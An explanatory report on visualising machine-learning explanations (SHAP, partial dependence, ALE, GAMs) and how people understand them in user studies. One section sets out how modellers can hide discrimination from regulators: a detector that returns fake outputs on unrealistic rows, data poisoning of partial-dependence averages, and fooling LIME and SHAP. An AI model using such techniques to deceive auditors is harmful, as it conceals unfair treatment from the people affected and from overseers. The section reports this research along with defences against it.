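# Visualising how machine-learning models reach their outputs, for engineers and users

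## What is shown, to whom, and how a display is judged

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure has fitted to past examples. A simple model may have three parameters, but a large language model has billions, too many for anyone to follow the arithmetic by reading it. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that looks for other ways to show people how models reach their outputs. In this report, a display is anything a person sees as an account of what drove a model's output, such as the charts, coloured images, graphs, dashboards and passages of text that XAI researchers produce.

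### From a computation to an action

In an invented example, a bank uses a model to estimate the chance that an applicant will repay a loan, and refuses anyone below 70%. The variables given to the model, such as income, existing debt and missed payments, are its input features. The estimate for one applicant is 58%, against an average of 75% across all applicants, so the bank refuses. An explanation method reduces the computation to a few scores: missed payments −12 points, debt −8, income +3. Each score is an attribution, a number for how much an input or an internal component contributed to one output, and its meaning depends on how "contributed" is defined. Here the scores add up to the 17-point gap between the applicant and the average. SHAP, a widely used method, follows this kind of rule. Another method might erase one input at a time and record how far the output moves, and its scores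 for the same applicant would generally differ. A designer draws the scores as bars. A loan officer concludes from the bars that the missed payments were decisive, and either tells the applicant so or overrules the refusal.

Errors can enter at every step of this chain, starting with the model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) built a model of New York apartment prices that added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. It badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. An accurate display of that prediction would look absurd because the model itself is at fault. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) point out in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* that an unreasonable-looking explanation may come from a fault in either the model or the explanation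 method, and that nobody can tell which by looking at it.

Scores can also misdescribe a sound computation. Many language models contain attention weights, numbers that set how strongly each word feeds into the next stage of processing, and researchers have often highlighted the words with the largest weights as the important ones. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, describes a test of this practice by Jain and Wallace. A model received two sentences, one saying that John travelled to the garden and one saying that Sandra did, and had to answer where Sandra was. Its largest weight fell on "garden" in the sentence about Sandra. Jain and Wallace then found another set of weights that favoured the sentence about John but barely changed the output. Critics replied that when a whole model has to be trained to use such alternative weights, they lie much closer to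 the original ones. Chaszczewicz treats the dispute as open.

The same attribution scores can lead a reader to different conclusions depending on how they are drawn. *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations* (Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example from a model of diabetes progression. A reader looks at a scatter plot of blood pressure against its attribution and wrongly judges by eye that blood pressure pushes the prediction up for most patients. The dots overlap, so the reader cannot count them. A beeswarm plot of the same scores makes the mistake obvious, because it spreads overlapping dots sideways until the width of the swarm shows how many there are.

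Readers need to know a chart's conventions, even when the chart is well chosen. Nuthalapati and colleagues describe people who look for a feature's value along the axis when it is shown by colour. On a chart of loan applicants, they would think a dot far to the right meant a high income, when it means that income raised the estimate a lot.

The last thing to judge is how people act on a display. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded a given percentage, with advice from a simulated AI. Sometimes the advice came with a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised, and sometimes with four photographs of plates it had classed as similar. When the advice was wrong, people shown the photographs answered correctly 63% of the time, compared with 48%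 for people shown the ingredient list. The list often contained evidence of the error, such as an apple identified as an avocado, but people followed the advice anyway.

Two of these failures need different remedies. A display may misrepresent the model, which training its readers will not fix. Readers may also misread an accurate display, and a more exact scoring method will not prevent that.

### Kinds of display and kinds of reader

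The loan officer's bars are a local display because they concern one prediction. A chart of how debt affects the model's estimates across all applicants would be global. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) use a rejected loan application as their local example and the key features governing galaxy formation as their global one. Someone who must justify a decision needs a local display, while a scientist, or an auditor looking for bias, usually needs a global one.

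The bars are also a post hoc explanation, meaning one computed after training for a model that wasn't built to be readable. The alternative is a glassbox model, whose structure a person can read directly. The apartment model is a glassbox because it is a short sum that adds a set amount for each bathroom and each square foot. The display is then the model itself, so there is little question about its faithfulness, which is how closely a display matches what the model computes. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the foundations of the field, prefer glassbox models where they are feasible, but concede that nobody knows how to build a large language model that way. Even a glassbox model can be inspected only in principle if it has thousands of terms.

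Some post hoc methods examine the model's internal workings. Attribution graphs, for instance, chart how internal features affect one another to produce an output. An internal feature is a direction or unit in a network that is active for some kinds of input. People or another model often label it. Research has shifted towards these methods faster than practice has. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 31% of recent explainability papers at three large machine-learning conferences concerned human-understandable concepts inside models and 19% concerned the mechanisms of their internal computation, with some overlap. Another 18% concerned attributions to inputs, including heatmaps, which colour an image by the score of each region. But when they surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post hoc methods, 71% had used attributions to input features and 12% had studied internal mechanisms.

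Whether a display is good depends on who is looking. Engineers want to find faults and can then change the training data or the model, so a display that reveals an undesirable pattern is a success. They also have time to run further tests, but they may not read displays fluently. *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) studied 18 practitioners at a large technology company and found that even self-described experts needed regular help with interpretability methods.

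A doctor or fraud analyst must decide a single case, often in minutes, and usually has no authority to retrain the model. A correct display can still add nothing to what they know. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that marks a breast lesion the radiologist had already found but gives no information about risk factors or what to do next.

An ordinary user who knows little about the model mostly wants to know whether to rely on its answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues allow that faithfulness may be unnecessary for that purpose. This seems right only in the sense that a display need not describe how the model works, since it still has to warn the user when something is wrong.

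### What researchers measure

Researchers usually test faithfulness by removing or altering something (ablation or intervention) and observing the output. If the bars show that debt mattered most, changing the debt should move the estimate more than changing anything else. Nauta and colleagues list many tests of faithfulness. One can apply the explanation method to a glassbox model and compare the method's scores with the model's known formula, or create an artificial dataset that a model can solve in only one known way and check whether the method identifies it. The tests measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another.

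Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures its plausibility, but doesn't show whether it is true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) that people who could judge whether an explanation was true would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

The other measures on the list require human participants, and the apartment experiments show how the measures relate to each other. Each participant saw an apartment and guessed what price the model would predict for it (*g*). The participant then saw the model's actual prediction (*m*) and gave their own estimate of the sale price (*p*). The true price is *a*.

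- The gap between *m* and *g* measures comprehension, or how correctly a reader can state what the display shows. A small gap means that the participant can anticipate the model.
- The gap between *m* and *p* measures reliance. A small gap is good when the model is right. When the model is wrong, it is over-reliance.
- The gap between *a* and *p* measures decision accuracy.
- Stated trust is whatever the participant reports on a scale, in this case from 1 to 5.

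Closeness to the model is an imperfect measure of reliance, because a person may have held the same opinion all along. So in one experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also collected an estimate before participants saw the model. They then divided the distance each person's estimate moved by the distance between that first estimate and the model's. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million scores 0.5.

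In four experiments with 3,800 participants, only the presentation of the model varied. People saw a model with either two or eight input features, and saw either its formula or only its prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two models made the same predictions for nearly all of them. People who saw the two-feature formula were clearly the best at guessing the model's output. However, on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula, although following it would have improved their estimates.

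The more worrying result concerned the model's largest error, a price that was far too high for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see a formula corrected this price less than people who could not, probably because the coefficients overloaded them and they failed to notice the odd layout. When the experimenters added a line of text pointing out the layout, the difference essentially disappeared. So the formula helped people anticipate the model's prices but did not help them judge when to rely on those prices.

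A display can also be faithful but useless for a decision. If the bank's model would have approved the applicant at a different age, a display showing this is faithful, but the applicant cannot change their age. Automatic scores for heatmaps are also poor predictors of how well people will decide with them. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, asked 320 lay people and 11 experts to judge whether an image classifier's labels were correct, and found that three common scores correlated poorly with the accuracy of people and classifier together. Those scores are higher when a heatmap overlaps a box that a person drew around the object. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, they therefore measure plausibility, so the result casts doubt on popular scores but leaves open whether real tests of faithfulness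 would do better.

Trust is the hardest of the measures to interpret because it doesn't always track performance. In the food experiment, people who saw either kind of explanation trusted the AI more than people who saw its advice alone (3.56 against 3.17 out of 5) and answered more accurately (74% against 68%). But people trusted the AI more with the ingredient list than with the photographs, even though the list left them worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

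### Three levels of testing

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to real use. The easiest to run, which they call functionally grounded, involves no people. A researcher computes a score, such as the length of an explanation or its agreement with the model after a deletion. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this appropriate mainly when earlier studies with people have validated the type of explanation, when a method is still immature, or when an experiment on people would be unethical.

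Human-grounded evaluation has people, often crowd workers, do a simplified task. They may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what change to the input would change the output. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) scores explanations by dividing the accuracy of people who learned to predict the model with explanations by the accuracy of people who learned without them. A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference to accuracy. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) recommends much the same comparison for explanations of a network's internal components, and adds a task in which people find the cause of an error.

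The top level is application-grounded evaluation, in which practitioners do their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want these studies to compare the results with how much an explanation written by another person would have helped, but few do.

The simpler levels of evaluation are useful only if their results carry over to the real task, and Buçinca and colleagues found direct evidence that they may not. Before the experiment in which people judged the food themselves, they ran a simplified version in which 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In that version, 62% preferred the photographs. Among the 65 people who saw explanations while making their own decisions, 63% preferred the ingredient list. The researchers suggest that predicting the AI's decision forces people to study its explanations, whereas people making their own decisions can skip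 them. This fits a small follow-up in which 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which also forces attention, and eight preferred the photographs. Even the decision task differed from practitioners' work, because the AI was simulated and the decision-makers were crowd workers.

There are good reasons to run some tests of faithfulness automatically, without human participants. Nauta and colleagues note that participants favour simple explanations that match their expectations, which penalises a method that accurately describes a strange model. They add that small changes in settings can produce thousands of variants, too many for any study to cover. The problem of scale has grown now that AI agents do interpretability research themselves. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which presents one such system, calls human judgement impractical for evaluating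 it and instead checks whether it reproduces explanations that human researchers published in six earlier studies. Tests of faithfulness are not evidence that a display helps anyone, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) lists confusing faithfulness with helpfulness as a common mistake in the field.

### How often anyone tests with people

Papers on explainable AI rarely test their explanations with people, though the exact figure depends heavily on how one counts. The lowest comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, by Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025). They found 18,254 papers with terms related to explainability and read the 253 whose titles or abstracts mentioned something like a user evaluation. Only 128 had tested an explanation with people, or 0.7% of the total. This method misses papers that mention a user study only in the body,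 so 0.7% is probably too low, but Suh, Hurley and colleagues note that even a tenfold error would raise it only to 7%.

Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify the 617 explainability papers they identified from recent years of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three large machine-learning conferences. About 11% claimed a user study, while 56% claimed a test of faithfulness. In 2025, the share with user studies was higher at a computer-vision conference (19%) and a language-processing one (20%). The language model agreed with a hand check of 25 answers 88% of the time. That is weak support for any single percentage, but the figure for user studies stayed between 9% and 11% at all six conference editions. For an earlier period, 2014 to 2020, Nauta and colleagues read 312 papers that introduced explanation methods and found user studies in 22%. The two reviews selected papers differently,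 so these figures are not good evidence of a decline. Experts in the relevant field took part in 23% of the user studies Nauta and colleagues found, so about one new method in twenty had been tested with the experts who might use it.

A fair estimate for papers at the leading conferences is therefore between a tenth and a fifth. Conferences on human-computer interaction, which these counts leave out, have a higher share, but their studies tend to be small. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 studies with between 3 and 680 participants, and 81 of them had fewer than 100. The quality of studies also varies. Suh and colleagues found 13 papers that did not report how many people took part, and many that evaluated a method only by asking participants whether they thought it was explainable.

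People who use these methods in their own projects are not much more careful. In the survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 12% had run a user study and 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Nearly a quarter had not checked whether their explanations were correct, in some cases because the explanations matched what they expected. Three quarters still said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. They may be right, but people who found explanations useful were probably more willing to answer the survey.

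## Curves showing how a prediction changes with one input

A bank that wants to know how its model treats debt in general, rather than for one applicant, can plot a curve. The horizontal axis shows the values of one input, in this case debt. The vertical axis shows what the model predicts at each value, or how much that value adds to the prediction. The prediction also depends on the other inputs, so whoever draws the curve has to decide how to handle them. Different choices give different curves for the same model, and the gaps between them can be large when inputs are correlated.

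### Four curves from one small model

Take a model with two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The most popular curve is the partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. To find its height at x₁ = 0.9, the software takes every row of the data, overwrites x₁ with 0.9, leaves x₂ alone, runs the model on each altered row and averages the outputs. It then repeats this for other values of x₁. For n rows, where x₂⁽ⁱ⁾ is the value of x₂ in row i:

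PD(x₁) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(x₁, x₂⁽ⁱ⁾)

Since x₂ averages ½, the result is the straight line x₁/2.

Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves use the same altered rows but skip the averaging, so each row gets its own curve, f(x₁, x₂⁽ⁱ⁾). *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) introduced them because the average hides how the model treats individual cases. Here a row with x₂ = 0.2 gives a line with slope 0.2, and the plot is a fan of lines with slopes from 0 to 1, whose average is the partial dependence curve.

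Both methods use rows that never occur in the data. The partial dependence at x₁ = 0.9 includes the prediction for (0.9, 0.1), although x₂ is never 0.1 when x₁ is 0.9. Apley (2016) warns in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* that a flexible model, such as a decision tree or neural network, can't be expected to be reliable so far from its training data. In the small example, the functions x₁·x₂, x₁² and x₂² make identical predictions for every row in the data, so no accuracy test on such data could tell them apart. But their partial dependence plots for x₁ are a sloping line, a parabola and a flat line, respectively.

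One way to avoid impossible pairs is to average the predictions only over rows that really have the given x₁:

M(x₁) = E[f(X₁, X₂) | X₁ = x₁] = x₁²

This plain conditional average wrongly includes the effect of x₂ in the curve for x₁, because the two inputs rise together. Even if the model were f = x₂, which does not depend on x₁, the curve for x₁ would still climb from 0 to 1.

Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), averages changes in the prediction instead of its level. Heiß et al. (2026), in *SAILS*, write out the version that software computes. It cuts the range of x₁ into intervals. For each row in an interval, it runs the model with x₁ at the upper end and again at the lower end, keeps the other inputs as they are, and subtracts. It averages these differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right. With ten intervals, a row at 0.85 contributes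 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.085, and the first nine intervals add up to 0.405. As the intervals shrink, the sum becomes an integral:

ALE(x₁) = ∫₀ˣ¹ E[∂f/∂x₁ | X₁ = z] dz = ∫₀ˣ¹ z dz = x₁²/2

The software finally shifts the curve so that it averages zero over the data, which here means subtracting 1/6.

| Curve | Result | Height at x₁ = 0.9 | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | x₁/2 | 0.45 | The average prediction if every row had this x₁ and kept its own x₂ |
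| ICE | x₁·x₂⁽ⁱ⁾ | 0 to 0.9 | The prediction for one row as its x₁ alone changes |
| Conditional average | x₁² | 0.81 | The average prediction for rows that really have this x₁ |
| ALE, before centring | x₁²/2 | 0.405 | The sum of small effects of x₁, each measured on rows near that value |

*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) gives the usual advice to reserve partial dependence and ICE for independent inputs and use ALE for correlated ones. But the statistician Grömping has argued that partial dependence is conceptually sounder than ALE. None of these curves shows by itself what would happen if someone changed the input in the real world. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) list unjustified causal interpretation as a common mistake in *Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models*.

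### Hiding discrimination in rows that never occur

A dishonest modeller can also use the impossible rows to hide how a model behaves. This matters because regulators ask for such plots. In its guidance, the US National Association of Insurance Commissioners expects insurers who set prices with tree-based models to provide plots relating each input to the predicted outcome.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, built a model that discriminates and still passes this kind of check. They added a detector to an ordinary model to tell realistic rows from unrealistic ones. Realistic rows get the original prediction, while the rest get whatever output gives the partial dependence plot the desired shape. In the small example, the modeller would keep x₁·x₂ wherever the two inputs are equal and return ⅓ everywhere else. Every real case would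 get the same prediction as before, but the plot would be an almost perfectly flat line at ⅓.

To train the detector, Xin and colleagues mixed real rows with artificial ones in which they had drawn each input independently. They tried the method on about 100,000 French motor insurance records and flattened the curves for the driver's age and the vehicle's value. They did the same for age and race in a model that predicted reoffending, using records of 5,855 people screened in Florida. Strong correlations between inputs helped the method but were not essential. In a simulation with six inputs, all correlated at only 0.3, the altered model kept 92% of the original predictions, yet its curves hid the effect of one influential input and showed an effect for an irrelevant one.

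*Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning* (Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek, 2021) describes an earlier attack that changes the dataset used to compute the averages, not the model. The attacker adjusts the other inputs until the curve has the desired shape, leaving the input on the horizontal axis unchanged. Complex neural networks were especially vulnerable. An auditor could defeat this attack by supplying the data, but that would not stop Xin and colleagues' method, which works on unaltered data.

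ICE curves are a partial defence against manipulated partial dependence plots. In the reoffending model, the fake outputs were visible when Xin and colleagues drew every ICE curve, but much less visible when they drew only the 10th and 90th percentiles. Xin and colleagues also assume that the regulator can't inspect the code, which would be a better defence than any plot. They advise against using partial dependence plots as evidence that a model is fair. That seems right even when nobody is cheating, because a model that doesn't take race as an input has no curve for race but can still discriminate through inputs that correlate with it.

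### When the curve is the model

The curves of a generalized additive model (GAM) need no averaging over altered rows. A GAM computes its output by adding up one curve, or shape function, per input:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Here β₀ is a constant and g converts the prediction to a scale on which the curves' effects can be added. For the risk of death, that scale is log-odds, on which one extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. To get a prediction on this scale, a reader can look up the height of each curve at the patient's values and add the heights to β₀.

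The best-known argument for such models comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but a less accurate program produced readable rules from the same data. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-hand account, describes one strange rule it produced, which was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. At the next project meeting, the doctors told the team that they considered asthma a serious risk factor, but that the pattern was probably real.

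Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain why. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The rule was true of the data and dangerous as a guide to care, because an asthmatic sent home as "low risk" would lose the treatment that had made the risk low. The neural networks had presumably picked up the same pattern. The team knew several ways to fix it, but could not tell what else might be wrong. Perhaps pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example. So they chose logistic regression, a much simpler model. On one dataset its AUC was 0.77, against 0.86 for the neural network. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random survivor.)

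Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM with a few added two-input terms on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression, so the readable model predicted at least as well as the others here. The asthma graph again showed lower risk, but this time an expert could delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Each curve averages zero over the training data, so removing one doesn't push predictions up or down overall. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The 1990s team had missed both, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause.

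An expert who redraws the asthma term has to guess its height, because the data can't show how asthmatics would have fared with ordinary care. The curves for related inputs, such as wheezing, may also include some of the benefit of intensive care, and redrawing the asthma term wouldn't change them. Whether the model needs editing depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unedited model a good one for health insurers, who want to forecast deaths under the care patients actually get.

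The pneumonia graphs also show what happens where data are thin. Risk appeared to fall after age 100, but very few patients were over 95, and Caruana and colleagues thought the drop probably wasn't real. The heart-rate curve ran smoothly from 40 to 120 beats per minute, although no patient had a recorded rate in that range, because staff had entered normal rates as 0. A histogram under the curve makes such gaps visible. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which fits GAMs to genetic sequences, draws one under every curve and advises readers to check how many sequences support each change in direction. The same precaution makes sense for partial dependence plots, whose lines look the same whether they are based on thousands of rows or none.

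### The case for glassbox models, and the reply

Rudin (2018) concludes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should design models for such decisions to be readable from the start, instead of building black boxes and explaining them afterwards. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and doubts that a black box is ever necessary when the stakes are high. The pneumonia case supports this view because the team could see a dangerous pattern before it hurt anyone, and the readable model was as accurate as the alternatives.

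Glassbox models can be less accurate than black boxes, though. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compared a plain GAM, which is only one kind of glassbox model, with XGBoost, a popular black-box method, on 24 datasets. XGBoost was more accurate on 12 of the 14 that involved predicting a number, and on 5 of the 10 that involved predicting a category.

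Glassbox models can also mislead when inputs are correlated. Suppose someone fits a GAM to the small example, where x₂ always equals x₁. The model could use x₁² and ignore x₂, use x₂² and ignore x₁, or use half of each. The predictions would be the same, but each version would give a reader a different idea of which input matters. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, show that this can happen even when the inputs aren't identical. They simulated an outcome that depended directly on three inputs, X₁, X₅ and X₆, where X₅ was roughly the square of another input, X₃. A GAM that used X₃ in place of X₅ had an average error of 0.539, against 0.528 for the GAM with the correct inputs. On real data, where nobody knows which inputs are correct, an analyst would have little reason to prefer either model.

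This also happens outside simulations. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020), Chang, Tan, Caruana and colleagues found that different training algorithms can produce contradictory GAMs with equal accuracy. They also found that GAMs using only a few inputs could miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly.

How much this weakens Rudin's case depends on what the reader wants to know. The curves of each rival GAM still describe that model exactly, so someone checking a particular model before it goes into use can find and remove an asthma term. The curves are much weaker evidence about the disease. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that adding or dropping an input and retraining would change other curves. For readers who want to learn from the data, Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts several equally good models, which seems sensible but gives the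 experts more to read.

### Opposite effects and regional curves

A flat curve can mean that an input has no effect, or that it has opposite effects in different groups. Suppose x₂ in the small example ranged evenly from −1 to 1, independently of x₁. Half the ICE lines would slope up and half down, and the partial dependence plot would be flat at zero. A GAM has a similar weakness because its single curve for each input has to average such groups together.

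ICE curves reveal the split but don't show which cases belong to which group. Regional effect methods, such as REPID and GADGET, search for the groups by dividing the data with simple conditions until the individual effects within each region are similar. They then draw one curve per region. These methods are applied after a model is trained, but *Interpretability-by-Design* builds the idea into a glassbox model called CALM. Its model of bike hire has separate hour-of-day curves for working days and days off. The 8 am hour adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. A plain GAM blends the two curves into one that fits both kinds of day poorly.

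CALM was never less accurate than a plain GAM on the 24 datasets, and typically closed about a third of the accuracy gap between the GAM and XGBoost. GAMs with two-input terms were still more accurate on 11 of the datasets, but those terms are drawn as heatmaps, and a reader has to combine several to work out the effect of one input. In CALM's model of rentals, temperature has one curve for the night and another for the day, so moving the hour from 6 to 7 am also changes what temperature contributes. A dotted line on the hour's chart marks this hidden jump, which ranges from 36 to 334 rentals.

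In a test, 25 people correctly answered 54% of questions about the effect of the hour with CALM's curves and 34% with the curve and heatmaps. The 13 who rated themselves advanced or expert scored higher than the full group with CALM's curves (65%) but not with the curve and heatmaps (31%). The experimenters did not balance the order in which people saw the two displays, so practice may explain some of the difference.

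### Smooth curves and jagged ones

The shape of a curve affects how hard it is to read. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, had 57 people rate the mental effort that GAM curves demanded, on a scale from 1 to 9. The number of kinks, meaning peaks and troughs, explained 86.4% of the variation in average ratings across 144 plots, with each extra kink mattering less than the one before:

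effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + kinks)

For one input, three types of GAM gave curves with 4, 6 and 50 kinks, which the formula scored at 3.9, 4.4 and 7.1. In a preliminary analysis, more people misread values from the curves that the formula scored as harder. The participants were better chart readers than most, since Kruschel and colleagues had excluded 26 others who failed to answer all five questions on a line-chart test. They saw each curve alone and without its context, so the study didn't test how well people understand a whole model. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, and the hospital-readmission model from the same paper had more than 4,000.

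Chang and colleagues found that tree-based GAMs, whose curves are jagged, were the most trustworthy overall, which is a reason for designers not to choose smooth curves by default. In the pneumonia data, a smooth GAM was only about as accurate as logistic regression and missed details such as a jump in risk at age 67, which may reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. Some jagged detail is noise, though, and a reader can't tell which parts by looking at the curve. Neither user study tested whether people can spot faults like the asthma term, although finding such faults is one of the main reasons data scientists look at these curves.

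## SHAP charts in the hands of data scientists

Data scientists look for faults like the asthma term in every kind of model, but most black boxes have no curves to inspect. A popular substitute is SHAP (short for Shapley additive explanations), a method and free software package that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP splits one prediction into a score for each input. It can also combine the scores from many predictions into global charts, such as a ranking of inputs by the average size of their scores.

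### Sharing out a prediction

The rule comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide winnings among players who earned them together. In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the gap between one prediction and the average prediction. Each input's share is how far it moves the expected prediction when the inputs are revealed one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

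Let v(S) be the expected prediction for someone who knows only the inputs in the set S, and let n be the number of inputs. The Shapley value of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out input i, including the empty set. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when input i is revealed just after the inputs in S, and the first is the fraction of orders in which that happens. The scores always add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. With 12 inputs there are 4,096 sets to evaluate, and each extra input doubles the number, so the software relies on sampling or on shortcuts for particular types of model.

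v(S) is the hard part, because a model can't run with an input missing. The software has to fill in a value, which raises the same problem as partial dependence plots. Suppose the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂, and that in the data x₂ always equals x₁, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the row (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the average is ½, which leaves ½ to divide between the two inputs.

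One option is to fill in the missing input with values from the whole dataset, whatever the known input is. Knowing that x₁ = 1 then gives an expected prediction of 1, while knowing that x₂ = 1 leaves it at ½:

φ₁ = ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − ½) = ½

φ₂ = ½(½ − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

The other option is to use only rows that match the known value. If x₂ is 1, x₁ must be 1 too, so knowing either input gives an expected prediction of 1:

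φ₁ = ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼

φ₂ = ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼

Now x₂ gets half the credit, although the model ignores it. Both answers are calculated correctly. The first suits an engineer who wants to know which inputs the model uses, but it depends on rows such as (1, 0.3) that never occur. The second uses only realistic rows, but mixes the model's behaviour with correlations in the data. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the second kind of average and then, to make it practical, assumed that inputs are independent, which leads to the first. SHAP charts have the same format in both cases, so the format doesn't show which average was used.

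SHAP's best-known rival, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), dates from 2016. As Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, LIME generates new rows near the one being explained, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the closest rows the most weight. The linear model's coefficients are LIME's scores. They estimate how fast the prediction changes as each input changes, whereas SHAP scores show how far each input has moved the prediction from the average.

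Both methods run the model largely on artificial rows, so a detector like the one Xin and colleagues used against partial dependence plots can fool them too. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues had already shown this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Their model used a sensitive attribute such as race to classify real people but a harmless input to classify artificial rows, and the explanations mostly reflected the harmless behaviour. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool than LIME because its scores must add up to the real prediction. Averaging only over realistic rows would in principle defend against this, but it would also give credit to inputs that the model ignores.

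### Bars, waterfalls and force plots

Accurate scores can still be hard to read, and SHAP's software offers several ways to draw them. In the invented loan example, the average estimate was 75% and the applicant's was 58%, with scores of −12 for missed payments, −8 for debt and +3 for income. A bar chart shows each score as a bar to the left or right of zero. A waterfall plot lays the bars end to end, starting from the average, so income raises the estimate to 78%, debt lowers it to 70% and missed payments lower it to 58%.

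A force plot shows all the inputs' contributions on one line. Income, which raises the estimate, forms a red block that ends at 58, and the other two inputs, which lower it, form a blue block that starts there. The plot also marks the average of 75, but readers have to subtract the red block's length from the blue block's to see how the estimate got from 75 to 58.

Collaris and colleagues expected the more elaborate charts to help because they show how the scores add up. In the first of two experiments, 267 crowd workers with at least a bachelor's degree answered nine questions about each of two charts explaining predicted house prices in Boston. The questions covered which inputs mattered most, which ones raised or lowered the price, and how several inputs combined.

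People answered about equally well with bar and waterfall plots, even on the questions about adding scores together, but did worse with force plots. In the fitted statistical model, a typical person would get about 87% of the easiest questions right with a bar plot and 77% with a force plot. This disadvantage largely disappeared when people had already seen another chart.

The researchers ran a second experiment with 279 new participants, redrawing the waterfall to run from top to bottom and moving the force plot's positive scores to the right. Participants' scores barely changed overall. The force plot no longer looked much worse, although the evidence that it had improved was weak. Collaris and colleagues still advise against force plots and tentatively recommend bars. Their advice seems reasonable because neither experiment favoured the force plot, but most of the evidence against it comes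 from the first. Self-rated skill with charts made no clear difference, and people who said they knew more about AI did slightly worse.

### Planted faults

These experiments tested whether people could read a chart, which is only the first step in finding a fault. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested the later steps in *Interpreting Interpretability*. They interviewed six data scientists about problems in their daily work, then built versions of those problems into a study for eleven others at a large technology company. The data came from the 1994 US census, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000.

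Six of the eleven participants used a GAM and the charts of InterpretML, a free software package. The other five used SHAP charts of LightGBM, a black-box model made of many decision trees. The two models were almost equally accurate. Everyone received a printed tutorial, explored the data and charts, and answered ten questions, six of which pointed towards the problems.

| Problem | How it appeared in the study | Found by (of 11) |
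|---|---|---|
| Missing values | For 10% of the high earners, the researchers replaced age with the average, 38 | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were separate types of employer | 1 |
| Redundant inputs | Two inputs held the same information about education, which split its importance | 3 |
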